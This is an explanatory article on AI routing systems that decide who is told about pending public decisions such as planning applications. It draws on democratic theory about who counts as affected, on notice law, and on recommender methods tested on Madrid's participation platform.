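# AI systems that decide who is told about a pending decision

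## How people come to hear of a decision

A *pending decision* is a choice that a council, government agency, online platform or private organisation has not yet made and that outsiders can still have some influence over. The *decision maker* is the person or body that will make it. People can comment on a proposal only if they hear of it, and there are far more proposals than anyone can follow, so software increasingly picks out which ones people hear of. A *routing system*, also called attention-routing AI, is software that decides which people receive notices about which pending decisions. A *notice* is any message telling a person that a decision is pending and that they can respond.

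Suppose a developer in an English town wants to turn a closed pub into flats and asks the council for permission. Someone next door will probably get a letter or see a sign on a lamp post. Someone five streets away who drank in the pub for twenty years, or who badly needs a flat, may not hear of the plan until the builders arrive. The OpenAustralia Foundation, a charity that emails Australians about planning applications near them, uses a very similar example to explain why its service exists.

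It takes six steps for a resident's view to reach the council. Somebody finds the application, estimates whom it concerns, chooses recipients and delivers the notice. Residents then respond, and the council reads what they sent. People did all six steps before AI, and software now has a part in each.

### From the application to the vote

A council has each planning application in its own files, but everyone else has to work to find it. Plota, a British alert service, counted 159,115 new planning applications across 389 UK councils in 90 days. In the United States, local governments often publish meeting agendas at short notice. *Localised agenda alerts create engaged informed citizens*, a 2025 mySociety conference session, attributed poor attendance at public meetings mainly to people not knowing about them. The speakers' remedy was a program that collects agendas from many local bodies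 and uses natural language processing (computer analysis of ordinary text) to tag items that match a user's interests. An Indigenous nation is piloting the program. Nearby towns and counties regularly leave the nation out of policy discussions, and its government has too few staff to search for agendas itself.

The next step is to estimate whom the application concerns. The oldest method is distance. Under the rule for Scottish cases in Highland Council's *Neighbour notification for planning applications*, the council notifies anyone with an interest in land that shares a boundary with the site or lies within 20 metres of it. Anyone can check this rule with a map, but it misses the pub's regulars who live further away. Keyword alerts can reach them. The Tampa Monitor, a local news site in Florida, began testing alerts for agendas that contain a chosen word or phrase, such as a street name.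 In *Agenda Keyword Notification Now in Beta*, Bishop (2026) conceded that the feature is not "smart", since it finds only exact matches. Machine learning can estimate relevance instead. The algorithms in FiscalNote's *Local Bill Tracker*, a commercial product, estimate which mentions of a topic are relevant to a client and filter out the rest. A *relevance score* is a system's estimate of how much a given decision matters, or will appeal, to a given person.

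Once there is an estimate of who a decision may affect, somebody still has to decide whom to tell. For certain kinds of planning application, English law requires the council to consult named bodies such as the Environment Agency. The law sets only a minimum for telling the general public. Under the government's guidance, *Consultation and pre-decision matters*, a council handling an ordinary small scheme must put up a site notice or write to the neighbours, and must publish the application on its website. Most larger or more sensitive schemes also need a newspaper advertisement. Councils have discretion to do more. Anyone may comment, even though councils do not have to try to tell everyone.

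Tunbridge Wells, in Kent, shows how wide the discretion is. Since April 2017 the borough has publicised planning applications by site notice and sent almost no letters to neighbours, according to Brenchley and Matfield Parish Council's *Email alerts for Planning Applications* (2025). People who want more can register an "area of search" and receive emails about it, but only if they know the service exists. An *affected person* is someone whose interests a decision may change, though who qualifies is disputed. *Selective notification* means telling some affected people but not others. Site notices, letters and email lists all result in selective notification, with or without AI.

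Delivery covers the wording, the channel and the timing. English residents normally have at least 21 days to comment, or 14 where the notice appears in a newspaper. AI now writes some of the messages. Columbia Journalism Review described Civic Sunlight, a service that uses language models to turn hours of council video into newsletters for some twenty towns. A digest of last night's vote, though, gives notice only of whatever the council left open. Most AI tools for journalism also work after the event, according to City Bureau's *Many Organizations Are Using AI Coverage* (2026). City Bureau, a Chicago organisation, coordinates a network that pays residents to attend and document public meetings, and it built a tool for the hours before a meeting. AI uses past notes to draft a short briefing on the agency, its regular speakers and its jargon, and human editors correct it. City Bureau's note-takers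 had known the date and the room, but they complained of walking into discussions already several meetings old and could not follow the argument.

The response may be a letter, a vote, a comment on a website or a short speech at a public meeting. The share of notified people who take part is the *response rate*. AI makes taking part easier. *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (Duck, 2026) described Objector, a British service launched in late 2025 that produces objection letters and committee speeches for £45. Developers have always had consultants, which most residents lack, so the tool narrows an old gap. Duck also reported that planning officers now receive large volumes of nearly identical letters, many with little connection to the scheme, and that the number of letters sways elected councillors even when the arguments are weak. One of his witnesses, Paul Smith, runs a land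 company that depends on winning permissions, so he is not neutral about objectors. But if Duck is right about councillors, the number of people alerted on each side matters a great deal.

Last, the decision maker reads the responses, or has software sort them first. Horton (2026) reports in *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* that the Department for Transport can receive more than 100,000 free-text answers in one consultation and now uses AI to classify them. Planners in Greater Cambridge and the University of Liverpool built a similar tool, PlanAI, for local plans. In its first trial it cut one stage of the analysis from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes, according to *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026), a post from the housing ministry's digital team, MHCLG Digital. The saving is smaller than it looks because some councils spent two to three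 weeks redacting and formatting responses and rerunning the tool. Greenwich found that the tool had tagged comments to the wrong policies. Some early reports listed the issues without showing how many people had raised each one, which is a serious omission if numbers sway councillors. When Greater Cambridge let respondents refuse AI summarising, about 5% did.

Central government has its own tool, Consult, for analysing consultation responses. According to a May 2025 record from DSIT, the science and technology department, a language model labels each response as for or against the proposal, extracts topics from batches of responses, merges duplicates, rewrites the topics in neutral words and then assigns them to every response. In a test of an early version, built on OpenAI's now dated GPT-4o, the software chose the same themes as a senior adviser 62% of the time. Two human analysts matched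 the adviser 70 to 73% of the time, but matched each other only 62% of the time. By July 2026 departments were on a waiting list, and the government planned a full rollout for 2027, according to its notice *Consult* (2026). However accurate such tools become, they summarise only the responses sent in, so they miss the views of people who never heard of the plan.

AI may also help with the decision itself. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) describes a prototype that triages applications and picks out the relevant policies, while a planning officer still decides. Such software raises the separate question of whether a public body must tell people afterwards that an algorithm was used in judging their case. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has opened a project on automated decisions by public bodies, as Duck noted. Caputo (2026),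 in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, goes further and treats AI models as close analogues of judges. People who learn of a decision afterwards can complain or appeal, but attention routing concerns only messages sent beforehand, when the recipient can still affect the outcome.

### Why notice has to be selective

The classic argument against telling everyone about everything, which might seem fairest, comes from a 1971 essay by Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes the essay at length. Just as more rabbits leave less lettuce, Simon argued, more information leaves less attention, because it uses up the attention of the people who receive it. In his words, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the burden therefore falls on the reader, and Simon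 invited his friends to work out what their newspaper cost them once they counted the hours spent reading it.

Plota's figures come to nearly 1,800 new planning applications a day across the UK. Nobody could read them all, but a determined resident could skim the four or five a day that the average council receives. However, councils have other business besides planning, and they are not the only bodies worth watching.

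*Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) recounts Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever there was a lot of world news. The ministry bought faster printers, apparently without asking whether the minister and his staff could read the extra dispatches. In a passage reproduced in *Information and Attention*, Simon says the crucial question about any information system is how much it will allow "to be withheld" from the rest of the organisation. A council that publishes every application on a website has the same problem, because it leaves each resident to select what to read.

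However, Simon was writing about firms and government agencies, where the people who filter information and the people who read it at least nominally work towards the same ends. A council and its residents may have different aims. Simon's principle alone does not distinguish between withholding what a busy resident would gladly skip and withholding what an embarrassed council would rather not announce.

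The political scientist Karl Deutsch, who spoke on the same 1971 panel, divided attention into a series of steps: recognising that something deserves a look, keeping track of it, interpreting it, deciding on a response, carrying out the response and learning from the result. An alert about the pub covers the first step and perhaps, with a good summary, some of the interpreting, but the resident must do the rest. According to Caulfield's summary, Deutsch also defended redundancy because overlapping channels keep a single bottleneck from eliminating information that matters. If a decision is announced by a sign on the pub door, a parish newsletter and an email alert, most people will hear of it more than once, but a few will be reached by only one of the three.

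### A chain of choices

In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) state Simon's problem more exactly. They call any system involved in directing attention an *attention allocator*, whether it is a social media feed or the chair of a meeting. An allocator fills slots with objects. A slot is something finite, such as a place in a feed or a minute of someone's evening, and an object is anything that can take it up. The allocator starts from a set of possible allocations, predicts the effects of each, combines the predictions into one measure of worth and carries out the allocations that score highest. The formula that combines the predictions is the *value model*, and it is a normative choice because it determines what counts as a worthwhile use of attention.

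Who gets an alert can depend on what the system's value model counts. Suppose the system can send one more alert about a council's pending decision on a pub, and there are two candidates. One lives next door and rarely writes to the council. The system predicts an effect on her of 9 out of 10 and a 10% chance that she replies. The other lives across town and comments on everything, with a predicted effect of 2 and an 80% chance of replying. A value model that counts only expected replies picks the man across town, while one that counts only the effect picks the neighbour. Both use the same predictions, and better predictions would not settle which of the two should get the alert.

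Recipients also allocate their own attention. Ovadya and Thorburn describe people as partially delegating this task to a system that settles which options they can choose from. Of some 400 applications that a council receives in three months, a resident's alert service might send her ten. She opens four and comments on one. Her silence on the other 390 does not show that she did not care about them, because the service did not send them to her. Nor should the service be credited with her comment, since it could not make her write.

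Longer chains are common. A program flags an agenda item, a local organiser decides whether to pass it on, and a parent decides whether to spend an evening on it. At the end of the chain, a tool such as Consult directs the attention of officials, whose time is also limited.

### Who runs the system

Somebody has to supply the value model, and operators want different things from a notice.

When the decision maker or its own platform sends the notice, part of the aim is to comply with the law. Slough Borough Council's *Publicity planning applications* says the council publicises applications because it has a legal duty to, and also to encourage public participation and inform people whom a change may affect. A council can sincerely want participation and still have reason not to seek more of it, because more comments mean more work. Councils have to decide applications within a set number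 of weeks, and Greenwich's last local plan drew 3,000 comments, which its officers had three months to deal with.

A *personal agent* is an AI system that acts for one user, including by choosing when to ask for that user's view. Here the recipient is also the operator, and wants to hear about the few decisions they would regret missing and to be left alone about the others. The user is not responsible for whether the council gets a balanced set of comments. The Tampa keyword alerts and the Tunbridge Wells search areas are limited forerunners because the resident sets the rule, although someone else runs the software.

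Third parties are the most varied operators. In October 2026 Moms for Liberty, an American parental rights group, announced a system that scans the agendas of more than 13,000 school districts every 12 hours for items on diversity programmes, gender policy, curriculum changes and Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. According to Fox News' *Moms for Liberty unleashes AI watchdog on 13,000 school districts* (2026), local chapters get a plain-language summary and an alert ready to share, with roughly 72 hours to mobilise parents before the vote. This is the group's own description, and it is too early to know how many parents will turn up. The group clearly wants its notices to bring in people who are likely to take its side. A parent who favours the policy on the agenda has just as much at stake but would hear of it through this system only by accident.

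Commercial vendors want paying clients. FiscalNote offers its customers the chance to act before decisions are final. The Riverfront Times' *St. Louis Startup Makes AI Listen to Government Meetings* identified the most likely buyers of one such product as companies, law firms and lobbyists, who already send junior staff to sit through meetings. Other third parties have no side in the decision. The OpenAustralia Foundation wants shared scrutiny of what people build and knock down. Racket's *Do You Know What Your Representatives Are Voting on Next?* (2026) reported that Minneapolis resident Ryan Campbell built a site that shows upcoming council votes and tallies what users think of them, and that he hand-delivers the results to City Hall.

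The Indigenous nation in mySociety's programme is using much the same technique as the lobbyists to find out about decisions that its neighbours had not mentioned. Third-party routing can make up for a decision maker's failure to inform people, as well as exploit it. The effect depends largely on who else is following the same agenda. If only one group's software follows a school board's meetings, the board may hear mostly from that group.

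## Who counts as affected by a decision

Anyone who sends out notices about a decision needs some idea of whom it affects. Political philosophers have argued about this question since the 1970s, mostly in relation to voting. They call it the *boundary problem*. Before a group can decide something democratically, somebody has to settle who belongs to the group. A vote on who belongs doesn't help, because somebody would first have to settle who could vote on that, and so on without end.

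The political theorist Frederick Whelan concluded in 1983 that democratic theory could not solve the boundary problem of who should take part in a decision. Arrhenius disagrees in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*. He argues that people should use evidence and moral argument to work out whom a decision affects, much as they would work out what makes a life go well, which does not require a vote. This seems right, but a council with a deadline for publicising applications needs someone to have worked out who is affected beforehand.

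### Affected or bound

The most popular answer is the *all-affected principle*, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, a collection of Roman law, that all must approve what touches all alike. The modern version comes from the American political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1970 called it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but almost immediately began listing problems with it. People in the same city have different stakes in schools and in zoning, so perhaps some should vote on one and not the other. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A Latin American friend of Dahl's suggested, half seriously, that his country's people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

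The main rival to the all-affected principle is the *all-subjected principle*, which holds that everyone whom a decision binds should have a say. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, finds it in Olympe de Gouges's declaration during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. The principle looks easier to apply, since a government knows whom it governs, while the effects of its decisions spread widely.

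The law binds more people than one might expect. Swedish seat-belt law would bind Arrhenius even if he never travelled by car, because the state could prosecute him if he did so without a belt. By the same reasoning, South African law binds everyone on Earth, since anyone who went there and broke it would be liable. Goodin points out in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024) that states also claim the right to prosecute foreigners abroad for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism. In *Enfranchising all subjected* (2024), Goodin and Arrhenius suggest treating the all-subjected principle as a subset of the all-affected one, so that being bound by a law would be one way of being affected.

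When a developer wants to turn a closed pub into flats, planning permission directly binds hardly anyone except the developer. If being "subject" to the decision means living under the council's authority, everyone in the borough has an equal claim to be told, including people who have never seen the pub, and nobody outside the borough has any. That rule would work for a ballot, but it is almost useless for alerts because it gives no reason to tell one resident rather than another.

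### Goodin's argument

The philosopher Robert Goodin pushed the all-affected principle as far as it would go in a 2007 article, "Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives". With some help from Lagerspetz's account of it, the argument runs like this:

1. Everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.
2. Whom a decision affects depends on what the deciders choose.
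3. What they choose depends on who the deciders are.
4. So nobody can select the deciders from a list of the people actually affected, because there is no such list until they have decided.
5. To escape this circle, we should include everyone whom any possible choice could affect.
6. People can always propose new options, and money or time spent on one thing could have gone on another. Some possible choice could therefore affect almost anyone.

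Goodin accepted the implication that, in principle, almost every person on Earth should have a vote on almost every decision, wherever it is made. He admitted that this was impractical and proposed looking for feasible arrangements that came close.

The weak point is step 2. Arrhenius tests it with two policies and two groups. Policy 1 gives group X 10 units of benefit and leaves group Y 10 units worse off. Policy 2 gives X 5 units and leaves Y as it was. If "affected" means ending up better or worse off than before, Y is affected only if policy 1 is chosen, so who counts as affected again depends on the outcome. Arrhenius instead compares the options with each other. On that measure, Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy is chosen. Similarly, the pub's regulars have something at stake in the planning application even if the council refuses it and nothing changes. The list of affected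 people depends on the options, so somebody can draw it up before the decision.

A weaker version of step 6 still holds, because somebody has to choose the options. If the council considers only flats or no flats, the people who would have liked a clinic are left out. Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, also defends counting only those actually affected, and treats the choice of options as a separate problem. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. Arrhenius is also willing to scale people's influence by the probability that they have something at stake, which would leave most people with little or no influence over most decisions.

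These repairs work fairly well for a planning application, which describes a particular building that the council can permit, refuse or permit with conditions. They work less well a few years earlier, when planners are deciding what the site should be for. At that stage the site could be used for almost anything, so almost everyone could be affected and would have to be sent a notice.

Lagerspetz objects instead that Goodin's ideal gives no guidance once we fall short of it. Suppose everyone in the world should decide, but they can't. We can't then assume that the nation is second best and the town third, because whatever ruled out the world may rule out the nation too. People took up the principle to help them draw boundaries, but on Goodin's reading it implies only that ideally there would be none.

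Goodin also thought that including too many people did no harm. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people and a million others vote on it too. The million have no interest either way, so on his account they vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz replies that people with nothing at stake often vote from prejudice, or from dislike of how their neighbours live. Even random votes rarely cancel out exactly. With a million of them, the gap between the two sides has a standard deviation of 1,000, so even if all 1,000 affected people voted the same way, they would lose about one time in six.

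Notifying too many people is less serious than giving too many people a vote. An unaffected person who gets an email about the pub loses a few seconds, and the neighbours are harmed only if that person writes in and the council counts letters. Duck reported that some councillors apparently do count them.

### Power in proportion to stakes

The pub's next-door neighbour plainly has more at stake than someone who drank there twice, but everything so far treats being affected as yes-or-no. Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". A person's stake is the difference the options make to her interests, which include how well her life goes as well as her money. Strong feelings alone do not create a stake. Arrhenius similarly holds that my disgust at what you read gives me no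 power over your choice of books, even if it makes me ill.

Suppose three regulars would each lose 1 unit if flats replaced the pub, and one person now living in a damp bedsit would gain 5. The pub survives by three to one if everyone has an equal vote, but the flats win by five to three if votes are weighted by stakes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey prove a general result about weighting votes by what each voter has at stake. Let *I*ᵢ(*x*) be how well option *x* serves the interests of person *i*, and let *f* be a concave function, so that a given gain in *I*ᵢ raises *f* more for someone who is worse off. In a choice between *x* and *y*, each person's vote has weight |*f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) − *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*))|. If everyone votes according to their interests, *x* beats *y* exactly when the sum of *f*(*I*ᵢ(*x*)) over all voters exceeds the sum of *f*(*I*ᵢ(*y*)). Because each option has a single total, the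 results cannot cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, as they can under ordinary majority rule.

As in the proof, senders of notices have to measure stakes separately for each pair of options. If the council had already approved the flats and was choosing between two colours of brick, the regulars would have almost nothing at stake, though the site and the developer were the same. The proof's weights also measure how much a person has at stake without showing which side she is on, so a sender can judge that a decision matters to a household without guessing how the household would vote.

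The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known objection to giving affected people a say. If four men propose to a woman, her choice greatly affects all four, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on whom she marries. Arrhenius answers that there are several kinds of influence. The woman has a veto, while the suitors have at most the right to make their case, which she can ignore. Depending on the decision, an affected person might be entitled to a vote, a veto, a chance to speak or a right to put forward proposals.

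Lagerspetz points out that Swedish and Finnish local elections once gave each voter between 1 and 100 votes depending on tax paid, and that defenders of such systems argued that the rich had more at stake. If influence should follow interests, it is hard to fault this argument except for measuring the wrong interests. Weighting by interests also requires prior agreement on what the issues are, whose interests they affect, by how much, and how to balance them, which are the things people argue about in politics. I find it hard to see how an election could avoid this problem. It is less serious for notices, because somebody has to rank the recipients anyway and a second reminder doesn't give anyone another vote.

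Differences in turnout can give more influence to people with more at stake, even without weighted votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey imagine a 40% minority with a lot at stake facing a 60% majority with little. If enough of the majority stay at home, the minority wins, as it would if votes were weighted by stake. A very effective alert service could therefore make the result worse by turning out people who care little about the decision.

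### Four people the council might miss

The flats' first tenants have no address near the site because their homes don't exist yet. If only harms count, as Lagerspetz assumes, a refusal doesn't affect them, because they stay where they are. If we instead compare how they would fare under each option, they have a great deal at stake, but nobody knows who they are. Suppose 3,000 households want one of 12 planned flats. Each has a 0.4% chance of moving in, so its expected stake is tiny, and a system that alerts only people whose stake is above some threshold would leave out all 3,000. Yet together they have as much at stake as 12 households whose homes depend on the vote.

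Stockholm held a local referendum on congestion charges in which only the city's residents could vote, and many people argued that suburban commuters should have had a vote too. Arrhenius uses the case to show that the boundary problem arises in ordinary politics. The all-affected principle supports giving the commuters a vote. The all-subjected principle might also support it, since drivers who enter the city have to pay the charge, although its defenders usually expect it to keep electorates roughly as they are.

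Future people cannot receive a notice or answer one. Lagerspetz thinks this puts them outside the all-affected principle, because appointing someone to speak for them may improve a decision but does not let them take part in it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have trustees represent people who can't represent themselves, and would have the whole electorate share that job for future generations. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, claims that we cannot affect people several generations from now, so leaving them out does not violate the principle. But a dam built badly today might harm people living below it in 2150. In practice, a sender can only notify someone who has agreed to look out for future people.

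The last case is a nurse who works nights and rents a room behind the pub. She doesn't know that the plans put the bin store and the delivery bay under her window. If stakes are interests and not feelings, she has a stake whether or not she knows about it, so she counts under the all-affected principle. But she will not search the council's website or sign up for alerts, as residents of Tunbridge Wells can, because she has no reason to think there is anything to find. A notice would make the most difference to her, and any system that waits for people to express an interest will miss her.

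### A right to be told

If the nurse has a right to a say, she presumably also has a right to be told about the decision, since she can't have a say in something she hasn't heard of. A right doesn't always include the means to use it. The right to vote, for example, doesn't entitle anyone to a lift to the polling station. But a voter without a lift can look for one, while someone who hasn't heard of a decision doesn't know to ask about it. So a right to a say plausibly includes a claim that the decision maker will make a reasonable effort to let people know, though not a guarantee that everyone will hear.

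A person can also have a right to be told about a decision without a right to vote on it. Lagerspetz rejects the strong principle but keeps a weaker one: being significantly affected normally gives a person a right to be heard, which may include rights to be informed, to be consulted, to complain or to appeal. Employees and hospital patients often have such rights without an equal say in how the institution is run. Owen argues that there is a duty to justify a decision to the people it affects, though being affected does not by itself entitle them to join the group that makes it. A council can hardly meet that duty to the nurse if she never learns about the bin store.

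Being told about a decision is useful even to people with no formal role in it. Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant across the water from Copenhagen, and Arrhenius notes that the Danes had hardly any democratic influence over the site. They could still lobby the Swedes, but only because they knew about the plan. Fung and Gray likewise count speaking at a council meeting, joining a march or writing an opinion piece as forms of influence, and all of these require notice. People can also use a warning to prepare, as the nurse might by looking for another room.

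The boundary problem is easier for notice than for decision-making, because the group told about a decision can be larger and less precisely defined than the group that makes it. Under the arguments above, the decision maker has the duty to give notice. If a council has given the notice it owes, a campaign group that alerts only its supporters doesn't violate anyone's right to be told.

### Where the law draws the line

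Courts and legislatures have had to set rules on notice before philosophers agreed on who counts as affected. The leading American case on notice is *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). A New York bank had pooled 113 trusts in one fund and asked a court to approve its accounts, which would stop the beneficiaries from suing later over how the bank had managed the money. State law required only a newspaper advertisement. The Supreme Court held that notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances, to apprise interested parties" and to give them a chance to object. The bank had the names and addresses of many beneficiaries, so it had to write to them. The newspaper advertisement was enough for people it could not identify or find with reasonable effort.

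The Court did not require every letter to arrive. Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that the beneficiaries all wanted an honestly run fund, so if most of them heard about the case, their objections would protect the rest. That reasoning works for a trust but not for the pub, where the people who get letters may want the opposite of what the others do, and telling most people could leave one side unheard. *Mullane* also rests on the constitutional protection of life, liberty and property, so a regular who merely loved the pub would have no claim under it.

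The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental decisions whose parties include the EU and the UK, uses a broader definition. Its "public concerned" includes people whom a decision affects or is likely to affect, and people with an interest in it. Environmental organisations that meet national requirements count automatically, which gives future people at least indirect representation. For projects such as nuclear plants and large waste sites, governments must inform the public concerned early, and the wider public may also comment. The treaty forbids discrimination by citizenship or place of residence, so people in Copenhagen would have a strong claim to be told about a new Swedish reactor.

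Planning rules use crude tests of who is affected. In England, when a council publicises an ordinary application by letter instead of by site notice, it must notify any "adjoining owner or occupier" under the 2015 order on planning procedure, so a tenant next door counts. For many planning hearings in California, the state's Government Code requires notice to the owners of property within 300 feet, as listed on the latest tax assessment roll. A landlord in Nevada gets the letter, but the family renting his house beside the site need not get one. San Francisco's own rules add occupants for many projects, where practicable. The state rule presumably uses owners because counties already have a list of them.

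Both rules use distance as a proxy for being affected. Goodin explains that this once made sense for voting because people who live near each other tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply, over a wider range of matters and with more certainty. He argues that distance has become a poor proxy now that governments and companies affect people far away. He is writing about states. For a building site, nearness is still a good guide to who will be affected by noise, shade and parking, but not to who needs a flat.

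### Decisions about data and AI

Some decisions have no physical site, so distance can't determine who is affected. When a company chooses how its hiring software will score applicants, the people with the most at stake may be spread across a continent. Kaminski and Malgieri (2025), in *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, argue that those people should take part in governing such systems, both as individuals and as groups. Privacy law traditionally protects individuals, but a hiring algorithm biased against women disadvantages them as a group, and one person's decision to share data lets a company draw inferences about many others. For example, someone who sends a DNA sample to a testing firm also reveals information about relatives who never agreed to share it.

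Several laws now provide for involving affected people, though mostly through weak requirements. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to seek the views of the people whose data they use when they assess risky processing, but only "where appropriate". Colorado required its task force on facial recognition to include representatives of affected groups. Under a November 2024 draft of California's privacy rules, a company's risk assessment "may" involve outsiders, so a company could comply without involving any. Kaminski and Malgieri attribute this weakness to an odd alliance between community activists, who want participation because it could give people power to refuse a system, and risk managers, who want it because it helps an organisation run the system with fewer problems.

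They propose treating affected people as "rights-holders". Groups could challenge a system's output once it was in use, and a successful challenge could change the system's design or even end its use. Somebody must still say who is affected, and Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that for general-purpose AI the answer keeps changing as people find new uses for it. This is a practical form of the problem in Goodin's step 6. Cohen and Suzor want ways for the public to contest decisions collectively, partly to protect people whom nobody thought to include.

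### When software predicts who is affected

A routing system that uses personal data could find people whom the planning rules miss. It might infer from a tenancy record, a work pattern and the plans that the delivery bay will wake the nurse, or use property searches to find households that want a flat. This could also change what the law requires. *Mullane* excused the bank from writing to people it could not reasonably find. If finding them becomes easy, a court could decide that a newspaper advertisement is no longer reasonable, though privacy law may stop a council from collecting the data it would need.

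Predicting who is affected also produces errors. Suppose a decision seriously affects 200 of a town's 50,000 adults, and the software correctly flags 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It sends notices to 180 affected people and 996 unaffected ones, and misses 20 affected people. Sending nearly 1,000 unnecessary emails may be acceptable if it reaches those 180 people, and a 300-foot notice radius might do much worse. But the 20 missed people are unlikely to be a random selection, because people who pay cash, share a phone or have just moved to the town leave less data to predict from.

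A notice can also reveal the prediction behind it. Suppose a council writes about the closure of a debt advice centre only to households that a model predicts are in debt. Each letter would reveal the council's suspicion to whoever opens it, which a site notice on the centre's door would not do. The model may infer debt from other people's data, as in Kaminski and Malgieri's examples, so even a person who has carefully shared nothing may get the letter.

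Visibility is the hardest feature of a fixed notification rule to replace. A tenant in California can read the 300-foot rule, discover that it covers only owners and campaign to change it. If a model gives her a score of 0.31 and the cut-off is 0.35, she gets no letter and does not learn that she was scored. She could contest the result only if the operator published how it chose recipients and let people check their own results, and even then she would need a reason to look. A public register of every pending decision and a sign on the lamp post would still help her, because neither depends on a prediction of what she cares about.

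## How a system estimates what matters to whom

Software can predict what someone cares about only from the records it has. These records usually cover what a proposal says, where it would take effect, and what people have followed, clicked or written before. Most research on using such records for public decisions comes from participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects, discuss them and vote on how to spend part of a city's money. Janssens and Van De Putte (2026), in *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*, collected 19 cases from four participation platforms and found a median of 628 proposals per case. The mean was 2,724 because a few cases were very large, including a Europe-wide process that drew 18,859.

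A website can use relevance scores to sort its list of pending decisions, and an alert service can use them to send a message whenever a score passes a cut-off. Both rely on the same estimate, so they share its mistakes. The mistakes matter more for alerts, because a reader can scroll down to find a decision that was ranked too low but can't check alerts that were never sent.

### Content, other users and place

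Consul, open-source software that Madrid developed in 2015 and many other cities now run, uses one of the simplest methods. According to Consul Democracy's *Debates and proposals recommendations*, when a logged-in user asks for recommended proposals, the software finds those that share a tag with any proposal she follows. It leaves out her own proposals, the ones she already follows and the ones that already have enough votes, then lists the rest with the most-voted first. A user who follows nothing gets an empty page and a message asking her to follow something, even if, like the night nurse, she doesn't know about a bin store planned for under her window.

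Consul's method is a basic form of *content-based* matching, which compares what a proposal is about with what a person has shown interest in. *Personalized recommendations in e-participation* (Cantador, Bellogín and colleagues, 2017) describes a fuller version built for Decide Madrid, the city's own Consul site. This version represents each resident and each proposal as a row of numbers, one per tag, and compares the rows. The tags were messy because residents had made up 2,967 of them. The team sorted the 150 most common into 30 topics by hand. A program then added any other tag that was fewer than three letter changes from one already in a topic, so *alcaldesa* (a female mayor) joined *alcalde*. This rule takes little computation, but it can group unrelated short words such as *casa* (house) and *caza* (hunting), which differ by one letter.

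Newer systems compare meanings instead of tags. A language model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts on similar subjects get similar lists. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) describes CongressRA, a research assistant for studying the US Congress, which compares the embedding of a search phrase with those of bill summaries. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated, and keeps bills that score at least 0.4. A search on immigration reform returned 100 bills, one of which had become law. Someone has to choose the threshold, and a higher one would drop some relevant bills along with some irrelevant ones.

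*Collaborative filtering* uses other people's behaviour instead of the text. Suppose Ana and Ben have both commented on a bus lane and a bike rack, and Ben has also commented on a zebra crossing. A user-based method treats Ben as similar to Ana and recommends the crossing to her. An item-based method compares the proposals instead. If most people who commented on the bus lane also commented on the crossing, it recommends either one to anyone who commented on the other. *Matrix factorisation* uses the whole table of users and proposals. It gives every user and every proposal a short list of numbers, adjusts the numbers until multiplying the lists together roughly reproduces the comments people made, and uses the same multiplication to estimate the table's empty entries.

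Collaborative filtering can find links that no one would spot in the text, but it has no data to use when a proposal has no comments or a person has never used the site. Engineers call this the *cold start* problem. It is serious for notices because every pending decision starts with no comments, and the best time to hear about it is early.

Location matching recommends proposals for the district where a person lives or has been active. It is similar to the rule that sends letters to everyone within 20 metres, but looser. Most proposals in Madrid could not be matched this way, because Cantador and colleagues assigned about 78% of them to the whole city and only the rest to one of its 21 districts.

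*Hybrids* combine these methods. Some use the collaborative method but count two proposals as similar if they share a district or a topic, whether or not the same people commented on them. A new proposal with no comments can then still reach people who commented on an older one nearby.

### The Decide Madrid experiment

*Recommendation Fairness in e-Participation* (Alonso-Cortés, Cantador and Bellogín, 2024) compared all these methods on four Decide Madrid budgeting campaigns from 2015 to 2019. It is an early result in a small field, and it covers both how accurate each method is and whose concerns it would show people. Summed over the four campaigns, the data contained 19,042 proposals, 50,243 comments and 12,868 users. The average user had commented about four times, so roughly 99.9% of possible user-proposal pairs had no comment.

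The researchers treated a comment on a proposal as a sign of interest. They would have preferred to use votes, but Decide Madrid publishes only how many votes each proposal received, not who cast them. They hid a fifth of the comments, had each algorithm recommend proposals to every user, and checked how many of the proposals in that user's hidden comments it had recommended. They repeated this for each fifth. Their main measure of accuracy was *normalised discounted cumulative gain* (nDCG), which runs from 0 to 1. A list scores higher when it contains more of these proposals and places them nearer the top.

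For the fairness test, they listed 16 minority or vulnerable groups, with help from a political scientist, and 16 neighbourhood grievances such as rubbish, noise and street drinking. They called the grievances NIMBY ("not in my back yard") issues. Keyword searches of titles and summaries put 1,549 proposals in the minority category and 1,263 in the NIMBY category, and the rest were classed as "other".

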